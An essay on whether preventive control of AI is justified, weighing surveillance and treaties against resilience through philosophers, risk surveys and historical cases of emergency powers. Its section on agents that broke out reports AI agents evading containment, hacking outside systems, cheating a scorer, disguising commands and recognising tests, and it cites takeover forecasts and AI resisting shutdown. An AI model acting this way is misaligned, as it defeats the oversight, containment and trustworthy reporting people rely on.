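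A government with the power to solve a problem won't necessarily use it well. Tabarrok points out that nearly every state subsidizes farming and fossil fuels in ways that do more harm than good, because the people who benefit are organized, unlike those who pay. This is a good reason to doubt that a world government would pursue safety for everyone. It doesn't show that total risk would rise, since Tabarrok never estimates how much danger the government would remove. He also accepts that modest international policing of nuclear and biological weapons could do some good.

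### A map of dangers and the enemies of tyranny

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković builds on Bostrom's framework but objects that it treats invention almost as a lottery. He wants researchers to map the possible technologies and how each depends on others, so that people can identify the catastrophic ones, Bostrom's "black balls", and avoid inventing them. He compares this to car repair, which looks hopeless to someone facing thousands of unfamiliar parts but not to a good mechanic, who carries a rough map of them in his head.

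A partial map seems feasible, since experts can already name some research that makes pandemics easier to cause. But a terrorist could use the same map to find dangerous techniques, the problem Bostrom's imaginary Szilard faced with the easy bomb. Somebody would also have to keep researchers away from the marked areas, and Ćirković does not say how. The map might at least narrow that control, because a government that knew which few techniques were dangerous would have less excuse to monitor a whole science.

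His other proposal is to shrink the apocalyptic residual, the few people willing to destroy civilization. Ćirković thinks totalitarianism creates many of them. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. After Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, she comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which surveillance meant to catch such people makes a society more oppressive and so produces more of them.

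Ćirković's evidence is thin, consisting of scholarship on the morbid side of totalitarian movements and a novel. He notes that in the novel, radical environmentalism turns an American billionaire into Ye's main ally, so tyranny is not the only cause. His proposal would also achieve little if Bostrom is right that halving the residual would barely reduce the risk from individuals. By the same arithmetic, doubling the residual would presumably raise the risk only slightly, which makes Ćirković's vicious circle less alarming. Opposing totalitarianism is worthwhile anyway, but he accepts that in an unlucky world something like the Panopticon might still be necessary.

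### Repairs that people can test

Much of this is piecemeal engineering in Popper's sense. A city can put air filters in half its schools and compare the number of sick children in each half. If the filters don't work, the city has wasted some money and can remove them. Different places can try different measures and learn from the results without silencing critics.

But Buterin's worldwide switch would be a single large system that nobody could try out in one city first. Publishing a powerful AI model is irreversible, and speeding up all technology at once, as Tabarrok recommends, would be an experiment on everybody. By Popper's standard, all three need more caution than filters do, even though they come from people who oppose central control.

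### When attack stays cheaper

Tabarrok's antidotes are open to Bostrom's objection that in some fields destruction may keep its advantage even after people have invented everything they ever will. In such fields, faster research would not produce an antidote.

MIRI thinks defensive technology is a noble aim but would not be enough. It gives biological weapons as a possible example of something cheap to use and too hard to defend against. Even where defenders would eventually win, they may be behind for a dangerous period, because an AI that can attack critical software may exist before anyone has secured that software. A superintelligence might also invent attacks nobody has prepared for, such as advanced nanotechnology or new methods of psychological manipulation. MIRI thinks it overwhelmingly likely that at least one such technology will be catastrophic and too difficult to stop.

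Defenders of resilience have a partial answer on biology. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can make each of these harder to get now. If an attacker has to get past three independent obstacles that each stop nine attempts in ten, only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds.

Defences that let through only one attack in 1,000 would be superb protection against phishing but not nearly enough against a germ that could kill billions, because after 1,000 attempts there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one had succeeded. The one-in-1,000 figure also holds only if the defences fail independently, and a superintelligence might look for a weakness that they all share. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the defences that stop criminals to help against a misaligned AI as well. They probably would help against a fairly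 limited one, but that offers little reassurance about an AI that is better than its opponents at everything.

### Software flaws in 2026

MIRI's warning about a dangerous period in computer security can be compared with events in 2026. That year, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organizations access to a powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find flaws in important software. The model could also carry out attacks. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Receipts Are In*, it was the first to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks from start to finish, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon did the same.

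The Next Web reported figures from the security company VulnCheck showing that the number of publicly catalogued flaws grew faster than the number attackers used. Newly published flaws rose 45 percent compared with the previous six months, while flaws with known attacks rose 10 percent. The share that attackers used fell to 1.4 percent, from a peak of 2.7 percent in late 2023. Attackers used about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, almost the same as the 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024.

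Attackers were neither more nor less likely to exploit flaws found by AI than other flaws in the first half of the year, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that 1.3 percent of the flaws found by AI were exploited. VulnCheck's researcher concluded that, for now, the most advanced AI was more likely to help defenders than attackers.

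It is less clear how many flaws have been repaired. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings through Glasswing, but VulnCheck could trace only 126 of them to published entries in the standard catalogue. Attackers are known to have used one of the 126. Some of the other findings may be duplicates, false alarms or flaws that programmers fixed quietly, but others may still need fixing. Resilient Cyber reports that Glasswing sent 530 serious bugs to the maintainers of free software in about a month. The American agency that analyzes catalogued flaws had already moved some 29,000 backlogged entries to "Not Scheduled".

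So defenders kept attackers from pulling ahead, but found flaws faster than they could deal with them. The figures also leave out undetected attacks, and a spy who has found a good way into a network will try to stay hidden.

The case doesn't clearly favor resilience over control either, because Glasswing used both. Selected defenders got the model before the public did, and that head start may partly explain the calm. The control was also limited, since a company temporarily restricted its own product and nobody had to monitor programmers or confiscate computers.

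Software is unusually easy to defend. Programmers can send a fix to a billion machines at almost no cost, and defenders can examine their own code more closely than outsiders can. Success in defending software is little evidence that we could defend against a biological virus, because immunity can't be sent to people the way a fix is sent to machines.

### What resilience can handle

The evidence and arguments suggest the following limits:

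| Danger | How far resilience can help |
|---|---|
| Phishing and most software attacks | A long way, if organizations install repairs promptly |
| Natural pandemics and slower-spreading engineered ones | A long way, because partial precautions can shrink an outbreak |
| Attacks on old, neglected systems such as hospitals and power grids | Eventually, but these may suffer badly first |
| A germ that spreads widely before anyone detects it | Somewhat, through clean air and checks on materials, though one failure could kill millions |
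| Bombs or other weapons that anyone could make from common materials | Very little, unless someone invents an antidote |
| A misaligned AI of limited ability | Probably a good deal, because secure systems give it less to seize |
| An uncontrollable superintelligence | Perhaps some delay |

Resilience works best when a failure is local and people can recover from it and do better next time. Most of the harm from AI so far has been of this kind, so resilience can replace much of the control that governments might otherwise demand. But it can't replace a limit on training if the danger is an AI that would defeat every defence at the first attempt.

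## How certain and how near the danger must be

A worldwide limit on AI training would protect people from an AI that nobody has built yet, so a government that imposes one now, or does anything harsher, has to rely on a forecast. Critics of preventive control often start with Popper, who thought that faith in forecasts about history had helped to kill countless people.

### Popper on prophecy

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper attacked historicism, the belief that history obeys laws that experts can use to predict its course. He dedicated the book to victims of the "fascist and communist belief in Inexorable Laws of Historical Destiny" (quoted in Marcuse, *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws*, 1959). His short refutation was that history depends on discoveries nobody can predict.

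Eclipse predictions are the obvious counterexample. Popper's answer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was that scientific predictions normally take the form "if X happens, Y will happen". An astronomer can unconditionally predict an eclipse next August only because she also knows where the sun, moon and earth are now. Popper thought such predictions were possible for the solar system because it is isolated and its motions repeat, unlike a society.

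A forecast of AI doom has two parts. The first is that if developers build a superintelligence with present methods, they will probably lose control of it. Researchers can test parts of this claim on weaker systems. The second is that somebody will build a superintelligence soon, which is much closer to prophecy because it depends on future discoveries.

Forecasts of safety have the same weakness, because they also depend on predicting what researchers will discover. This is true whether the forecast is that researchers will learn to control superintelligence in time or that AI will stall for lack of a discovery. Popper's argument therefore counts against confidence on both sides, and someone who uses it to dismiss the warnings can't then assume that all will be well.

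Marcuse found the argument inconclusive, because the growth of knowledge has historical causes of its own. He had a point, at least about AI, since companies buy chips and hire researchers to produce discoveries, and a forecaster can extend the resulting trend without knowing what the discoveries will be. Popper's reply was that a trend is not a law and may change within a decade after lasting for centuries. That is a good reason to state forecasts as probabilities, but not to ignore them.

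### Walzer's supreme emergency

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American political philosopher Michael Walzer thought that a state may almost never deliberately kill innocent people to save itself. The exception, which he called a supreme emergency after a phrase of Winston Churchill's, requires a danger that is both imminent and of an extreme kind. Defeat in an ordinary war does not qualify, however close it may be, and neither does a monstrous threat that is still far away.

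Walzer's main case was the British bombing of German cities. He thought Britain could plausibly claim a supreme emergency after the fall of France, when a Nazi victory looked close and Britain could strike Germany only with bombers. The claim lapsed once the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war and Germany was no longer winning, but most of the German civilians killed in the bombing died after that. Walzer did not require certainty, but he thought the bombing was more justifiable the more certain a German victory seemed without it. He also insisted that leaders who use the exception still bear guilt for what they do.

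Human extinction is an extreme danger, so whether AI passes the test depends almost entirely on how imminent the danger is. A superintelligence that might arrive in thirty years fails, while one that inspectors expect a particular data center to produce within weeks might pass.

Walzer designed the supreme emergency test for killing innocent people. A government can inspect a data center, like a restaurant kitchen, without meeting it. The test is relevant to a pivotal act that risks a billion lives, or to bombing a building with engineers inside. Walzer set a lower standard for attacking an enemy first, which requires an evident intent to injure, active preparation, and a situation in which waiting would greatly increase the risk. A reckless AI company could meet the last two conditions without an evident intent to injure. MIRI's draft treaty presumes intent, which makes an attack easier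 to justify even though the company is no more dangerous.

Requiring the danger to be imminent may also stop working as a limit on emergency measures. Walzer wrote that nuclear weapons had turned supreme emergency into a permanent condition. If every new AI model might be the fatal one, officials could say the same about AI and keep the ordinary rules suspended indefinitely.

### Jonas's rule of fear

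The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas (1903–1993) would not have waited for the danger to be near. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that technology had outgrown people's ability to foresee its effects. When forecasts about a vast undertaking conflict, he wrote, people should give the bad forecast more weight than the good one.

Jonas had several reasons. Modern technology takes a few enormous steps, so it has less room for mistakes than evolution, which takes many small ones. Technical developments also gather momentum, so people may be unable to reverse them later. Above all, he thought nobody had the right to gamble with the existence of humanity. In his view, a statesman may stake everything to escape destruction, but not to reach a better world, because people can live without the greatest good. An AI company that accepts some risk of killing everyone in return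 for abundance is making the bet that Jonas ruled out.

Jonas was not a utopian. His book's German title is a reply to *The Principle of Hope*, by the Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch, whose utopianism he criticized at length. Yet he thought an autocracy could impose unpopular sacrifices more easily than a democracy, and he discussed the advantages of a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny", though he was comparing forms of government and did not call for a dictator. He saw these advantages without having any ideal society in mind, which is a problem for defenders who think that having no blueprint makes them safe. Popper's work supplies an answer, since a tyrant who silences his critics will not stay well informed for long.

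Jonas's rule is also hard to apply when every option comes with a bad forecast. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that precautionary rules in general have this problem, because regulation creates risks too, so a rule against taking risks forbids every option. Jonas wanted to protect humanity's essence as well as its existence, and a permanent police state would threaten that essence. Under his rule, governments should therefore fear the Panopticon as well as AI.

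The rule also has no minimum probability, so it treats a one-in-ten danger much like a one-in-a-billion danger. It gives a good reason to make whoever takes the risk justify it, but a government deciding how much coercion to use still needs some idea of the odds.

### What experts estimate

Researchers have gathered those odds in several ways, with very different results. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Other respondents, asked about the same outcome resulting from human inability to control AI, gave a median of 10 percent. The second outcome is only one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Evidently many respondents did not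 have a settled number in mind.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute paid AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, to spend months debating the risk of extinction from AI. The experts ended with a median estimate of 3 percent by 2100, and the superforecasters ended at 0.38 percent. The debate hardly narrowed the gap. Both groups underestimated AI progress. They gave an AI an 8.6 percent and a 2.3 percent chance, respectively, of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI models reached a gold-medal score that July. This is a reason to trust the lower extinction estimate less, though it doesn't show that either estimate was wrong.

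The institute later brought together sceptics and worried forecasters. The two groups finished about as far apart as they began, with the sceptics putting the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at roughly 0.1 percent and the worried group at roughly 20 percent. But the sceptics saw a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction or a drastic fall in human well-being within the next thousand years, and the worried group saw a 40 percent chance. Much of their disagreement was about how near the danger was.

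Paul Christiano thinks the danger is very near. He helped invent the standard method of training AI from human feedback, later ran the US government's AI Safety Institute, and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. He began his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to *Driverless* (Wells 2026), he meant a world in which AI systems are in control and people are as unable to stop them as a private citizen would be to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who hosts the lectures, also had a grim message, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field 2026).

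In an interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano put the risk of AI takeover over the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly above 10 percent if developers went full speed ahead. He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these figures imply a chance of more than 30 percent that a superintelligence built within the year would take over. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that he put the risk at nearly 50 percent over three years if the companies take no proactive steps.

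Few people are better placed to judge, but this is still one person's judgment. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who favor resilience over central control, argued in 2024 that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of past ones, but there are no past AI takeovers to count. They are right that the difference between 5 and 10 percent means little here. But a government that does nothing also relies on an estimate, because it assumes the risk is low enough to ignore.

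Waiting will not quickly show which estimate of the risk is right. Suppose one expert puts the risk at 10 percent a year and another at 1 percent, and an observer finds them equally credible. The first expert gives a safe year a 90 percent chance and the second gives it 99 percent, so one safe year moves the observer's odds only from even to 1.1 to 1 in favor of the lower estimate. Reaching 10 to 1 would take about 24 safe years. If the higher estimate were right, humanity would have had about an 8 percent chance of lasting that long.

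### Agents that broke out

Weaker systems have provided some evidence about the conditional part of the forecast. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack with their safeguards reduced. The models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot".

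Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, had expected a few stray agents. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra 2026) describes 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately but found a way to communicate, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Most of the attackers were looking for information about the automated scorer so they could cheat on their tests. In about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators studied, an agent pretended to run one command while running another.

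There have been other cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had broken into real organizations' systems. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, reports that agents in a British evaluation also took unauthorized actions online. The evaluator METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents defied their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

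A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that a takeover is coming. Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had left the connection open. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and found no model pursuing a goal of its own. The incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The newest of the three models involved stopped when it identified its target as real.

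The OpenAI case is harder to explain away, because those agents defeated the controls themselves. But they were trying to pass a test, which is very different from trying to rule the world. They got in one another's way, and the attack didn't raise their scores, because OpenAI's scorer never ran the check they were trying to fool. On this reading, the companies gave powerful hacking tools an impossible task in a poorly secured environment, and better security would solve most of the problem.

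That reading explains the agents' motives, but it gives less reason to be confident that companies can contain them. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside test environments. Cotra expects that within six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. She also felt that the July attack was more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full takeover, though nobody knows how to measure that distance. The incidents are good evidence that capable agents will break rules to finish a task, much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would seize power, and no evidence of when somebody will build one.

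Passing a safety test is becoming weaker evidence that an AI system is safe. Christiano warned in Toronto that AI systems can notice a test and change their behavior to suit it (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and a safe model passes a test 99 percent of the time. If a dangerous model passes 20 percent of the time, a pass lowers the chance of danger to about 2 percent. If a dangerous model recognizes the test and passes 90 percent of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9 percent.

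### Warnings that come too late

Bostrom's worry that a clear warning might come only days or hours before the disaster also applies here. He points out that the warning could even come afterwards. People may deny a danger until it is too late to act, or governments may be unable to explain the danger without teaching others how to cause it. Governments also have to negotiate an agreement, work out the details and set up institutions, and one reluctant country can delay all of this for years.

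OpenAI's timeline shows that the delay can occur inside a single company. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The people who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know how significant this was, and OpenAI uncovered the full story only after an alert on July 19, about eight weeks after the first signs. A treaty would take longer. After signing MIRI's draft, governments would still need months to reach the smaller chip clusters, while Christiano thinks superintelligence might be less than a year away.

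The last warning might also be the most confusing. Christiano told his audience that an AI resisting a shutdown could confuse people about what was happening. According to Gibbs, Christiano thought an ordinary person wouldn't be able to tell whether the trouble came from the AI or from a government or company abusing it.

So governments can't always wait for proof. But on its own, the timing problem can justify almost anything, because an official can always say that the evidence would come too late. A reasonable compromise is to prepare early the measures that take a long time to set up and do little harm while unused. Governments could register large chip clusters, train inspectors and draft emergency court procedures now. A worldwide network of cameras would also take years to build, but it would be dangerous even while unused.

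### A fixed rule and a graded one

The simplest rule would let governments use coercion only after somebody has demonstrably caused harm. This rule is predictable and leaves officials little room to justify coercion by imagining dangers. But the first such harm might kill everyone, and the rule would not let governments use coercion to prevent it.

A graded rule would require stronger evidence for stronger coercion. Courts already work this way. American police need less evidence to stop someone in the street than to search a house, and a jury needs far more to convict. For AI, the earlier test for people alive today gives a rough minimum: a measure must cut the risk of death by more than *f*, the fraction of remaining life it costs an average person. If the measure removes a share *r* of a risk *p*, it is worth having only if

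*p* > *f* / *r*

The table again assumes 40 remaining years of life. The costs and the shares of risk removed are guesses for illustration.

| Measure | Cost to an average person | Share of risk removed | Risk needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of large chip clusters | 1 day | 10% | 0.07% |
| Temporary ban on the largest training runs | 1 month | 50% | 0.4% |
| The same ban with limits on research | 6 months | 70% | 1.8% |
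| Freedom tags for everyone | 5 years | 5% | No risk is high enough |

On these guesses, the superforecasters' 0.38 percent would justify the register but fall just short of justifying the ban. The case for a ban lasting only a few years would be weaker still, because their figure covers the rest of the century. The AI experts' 3 percent would justify both, and the research limits as well. The tag would not be justified even if doom were certain, because watching the public would do little to stop a race between large developers.

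An estimate alone should not be enough for the harsher measures, because anybody can announce a high number. They should also require evidence about the particular project. Suppose a company's agents have broken into another firm's systems during a test, and the company now plans to train a much more capable model. The two rules would treat it differently as the evidence grew:

| Evidence | Fixed rule | Graded rule |
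|---|---|---|
| AI is improving quickly and experts disagree about the danger | No action | Registration and reporting |
| The company's agents attacked outsiders during a test | Fines and compensation for that attack | The same, plus an outside inspection before the next run |
| Independent investigators find that the new model hides its actions and the company can't prevent it | No action until the model harms someone | A short suspension by a court |
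| The company defies the court and continues in secret | No action, since no court could have ordered a suspension | Seizure of the chips, and force if nothing milder would work |

The fixed rule avoids a pointless delay if the new model is harmless, but a dangerous model may kill everyone before the rule can be applied. The graded rule risks a few weeks' delay to prevent this, but it gives more power to whoever weighs the evidence. Hayek's worry about official discretion applies here, though legislators could limit that discretion by writing the steps into law beforehand and letting independent investigators establish the facts. Deadly force would still have to meet something like Walzer's test, which requires a disaster to be close at hand.

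The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, mixes the two approaches. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, companies would have to report incidents that cause 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, but also warning signs such as a model sabotaging an order to shut down. The bill exempts anything that happens during structured testing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a company in the same position might argue that it had nothing to report. A graded rule would depend on evidence from tests, because people hope to see the danger there first.

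Christiano's request is modest compared with his forecast. He wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, because a rival who stole them could race ahead while the others slowed down. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), he told Patel that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. He thinks securing the algorithms would take perhaps six to twelve months, and admits that few people share his view. A government could justify enforcing such a pause by citing the break-ins that have already happened, and would rely much less on his 10 percent estimate.

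## Whether emergency controls stay limited

People who accept Christiano's forecast of an AI takeover may still doubt that a government strong enough to enforce a pause would give up its new powers afterwards. There is more evidence about whether governments give up such powers than about the danger of a takeover, because governments have claimed emergency powers many times. None of this evidence concerns superintelligence, and the nearest precedents are campaigns against overpopulation, surveillance of terrorists and dissidents, and weapons inspections.

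### Population control in India and China

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the American biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Many governments and aid agencies shared some of his fear. Preventing famine is about as negative an aim as a government can have, so what they did next is a fair test of whether a negative aim protects people from abuse.

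In June 1975 Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, had a state of emergency declared after a court found her guilty of electoral malpractice. Her government jailed opponents and censored the press. The official reason for the emergency was "internal disturbance", but the government, urged on by her son Sanjay, also used its new power to speed up sterilization. Doctors sterilized about 2.7 million people in the year to March 1976 and about 8.3 million the following year, nearly twice the official target.

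India never passed a national law making sterilization compulsory. The central government set targets for the states, which passed them down to teachers, police officers and clerks. Workers who brought in too few people for sterilization could lose pay. In some places people needed a sterilization certificate to get a loan or renew a license, and police rounded up men from some villages. The Shah Commission, an official inquiry held after Gandhi lost power, recorded 1,774 deaths linked to the operations and more than 500 complaints that doctors had sterilized unmarried people. Gandhi called an election in early 1977 and lost. The next year doctors performed fewer than a million sterilizations.

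China's policy lasted much longer. Song Jian, an expert on missile control, calculated around 1980 that the country's population of about one billion would pass four billion by 2080 if women kept having three children each. A rough check shows why. If each woman has *F* children and 2.1 would keep the population steady, each generation is larger than the last by a factor of

*R* = *F* / 2.1

A century is about three and a half generations. With *F* = 3 children per woman, the population grows about 3.5 times over that period, and China's large number of young people would have pushed it higher. With *F* = 2.3, it grows only about 1.4 times. Fertility had already fallen from nearly six children per woman in 1970 to under three by the end of the decade, so the frightening figure was based on the assumption that this rapid decline would stop.

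In an open letter in September 1980, China's Communist Party asked couples to have only one child and suggested that a different policy might be possible in thirty years. In 1983 alone, doctors performed about 20 million sterilizations and 14 million abortions, many of them under compulsion. The limit ended in 2016, after fertility had been too low to sustain the population for more than twenty years. Officials say the policy prevented 400 million births, but several demographers think most of those births would not have happened even without it.

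A defender of preventive control can object that neither aim was purely preventive. China's leaders also wanted a much richer country by 2000, and both governments had silenced their critics before the worst abuses. The objection has some force, because India's drive collapsed as soon as people could vote. But fear of famine did not restrain either government. Because of it, officials had numerical targets, which they kept pursuing even when people did not want to be sterilized. Milder measures were also available. In Bangladesh, fertility fell from more than six children per woman in the mid-1970s to about 2.3 by 2011 with far less compulsion.

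### A record of every call

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The president authorized the program for 30 to 45 days at a time until 2006, when a secret court took over and renewed it about every 90 days. The public learned of it in June 2013 from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor.

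The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent bipartisan agency, drew on classified files and briefings for its *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014). It found no case in which the program had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. In seven years, the program had arguably helped identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. The review could have missed plots that the program deterred, though there can't have been many, because the program was secret.

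The board found no evidence of bad faith or significant deliberate misuse. Only 22 officials could approve a number as the starting point for a search, and they needed a reasonable suspicion that it was linked to terrorism. The search could then reach everyone in contact with that number, everyone in contact with those people, and everyone in contact with them in turn. If each person had been in contact with 100 others, one number would lead to about a million people, or somewhat fewer if their contacts overlapped.

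Officials mostly followed the rules, but the rules allowed very broad collection. The law let the FBI obtain business records "relevant" to an investigation, which the government interpreted to include records of nearly every call in the country. The board concluded that the law did not authorize the program. It also warned of "mission creep", the tendency of a power to acquire new uses. Two of the board's five members dissented, according to Free Government Information.

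The oversight board had no members from January 2008 to August 2012, and its chairman took office about a week before the first Snowden story.

### Readers and neighbors

Surveillance can change people's behavior even if nobody misuses the records. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) tested whether people avoided lawful reading after the Snowden leaks. He counted monthly visits to 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as "car bomb" and "Al-Qaeda", from January 2012 to August 2014. The monthly average fell by about 19 percent after June 2013.

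Traffic to English Wikipedia as a whole fell too, so Penney also estimated the sudden change in June and compared it with the general decline. After he removed the article on Hamas, which had huge peaks in traffic during two wars in Gaza, the drop was just under 25 percent, compared with about 15 percent for Wikipedia as a whole. The leaks might explain the difference of about 10 percentage points. Monthly visits to the remaining articles had been rising, and they also began to fall.

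Penney's evidence for a lasting effect is weaker than his evidence for a sudden one, because the change in trend was not statistically significant when he included the Hamas article. He had no true control group and could not tell which countries the readers were in, or whether they had found the same information elsewhere. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have raised interest in terrorism just before the leaks. The study is still a reason to expect some people would stop reading about AI if they knew governments were looking for secret AI researchers.

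The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, watched people much more closely. In the 1980s it had about 85,000 employees and 142,000 unofficial informers, ordinary people who reported on friends, neighbors and colleagues. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, studied how this surveillance affected East Germans after the regime fell.

East Berlin controlled almost all policy, but each Stasi district office decided for itself how to watch its territory, so counties on either side of a district border could be much alike except in the number of informers. The researchers used this difference. They linked the number of informers per resident in each county to surveys of people who had lived there just before the Berlin Wall fell, and followed those people for up to twenty years.

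People from more heavily watched counties trusted strangers less and took less interest in politics. An increase of one standard deviation in spying, or about one more informer for every 700 residents, lowered trust by a tenth of a standard deviation. It also reduced income by €84 a month and raised the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points.

Every county had informers, so these are the effects of more spying compared with less. Counties might also have differed in ways the researchers did not measure, although the results held up in many checks. Most importantly, the Stasi relied on people betraying their acquaintances. Someone wearing a freedom tag would have less reason to suspect a friend of reporting on them, because the tag would already be monitoring them. Scher's proposal to use paid whistleblowers and undercover recruiters to find secret AI projects is closer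 to the East German case. At the Stasi's rate, there would be about 420 informers among 50,000 AI researchers.

### Facial recognition and protest

AI can do some of the informers' work. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examined facial recognition in China. Its data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT Study Reveals How AI Helps China's Authoritarian Regime Stay in Control*.

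Local police agencies bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after an episode of unrest. To test whether the AI reduced unrest, the researchers used the weather, which affects whether people protest but not what the police have already bought. Weather that usually led to unrest led to less of it where the police had already bought more of this AI. AI bought by other local agencies had no such effect, which suggests that police use made the difference.

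The researchers do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI. They had to infer the purpose of a contract from its timing. Their record of unrest comes largely from news reports, so if places with more cameras also had stricter censorship, some protests there may have happened but gone unreported.

Two other findings bear on whether surveillance stays limited. Agencies that bought more AI later hired fewer police staff, and a government that needs fewer people to enforce its orders has less to fear from their refusal. The companies that won these contracts also developed new products, and a tool bought to watch one city can end up in many others. Two years after a first contract that followed unrest, a company was producing about 49 percent more software, including software for private customers, and such companies were three times as likely to start exporting.

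Verification tools could spread in the same way. Scher wants better lie detectors so that researchers and officials can show they are obeying a ban. 80,000 Hours points out that lie detectors could also help stabilize a totalitarian regime by letting it keep out officials who did not believe in its ideology.

### Inspectors who stayed with the weapons

Arms inspection has a better record. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear material in more than 180 countries, and in nearly seventy years its inspections have not turned into general surveillance of their citizens. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be fifteen or more nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine today. Alliances and the cost of building a bomb explain part of this, but inspections probably helped.

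Inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have sometimes failed. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993 and later built a bomb. Before 1991, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Saddam Hussein's government worked on a secret bomb program. The IAEA responded by drafting an additional agreement in 1997 that gives inspectors wider access. This expanded the controls, but each country could decide whether to accept the change, and more than 140 have.

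The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 goes further on paper. Any member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. Scher reports that no member has ever used this power. The convention's executive council can block a frivolous request, but only if three-quarters of its members vote against the inspection within 12 hours. MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, would require its council's consensus for a surprise inspection.

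Deterrence is unlikely to explain why no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has requested a challenge inspection, since none did so even after Syria joined and then used sarin. Governments seem to have been reluctant to start a confrontation or invite demands for inspections of their own sites. The power stayed limited partly because it was too awkward to use, so a similar power might not be a reliable way to find a hidden AI project.

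Arms inspection expanded beyond its original purpose most clearly where the inspected country had not freely consented. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations forced Iraq to admit weapons inspectors. American intelligence agencies used the inspectors' work as cover for eavesdropping on Saddam Hussein's security forces, as US officials acknowledged in 1999. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded, saying that Iraq still had forbidden weapons. UN inspectors had returned before the invasion and found no stockpiles, and the invaders didn't find any either. Under MIRI's draft, governments could likewise order strikes based largely on their own intelligence.

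### A company that tried to set the limit

In 2026 Anthropic tried to use contract terms to limit surveillance. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the company let national security agencies use its AI model Claude but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare". In January, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused such a term in February. In March, Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

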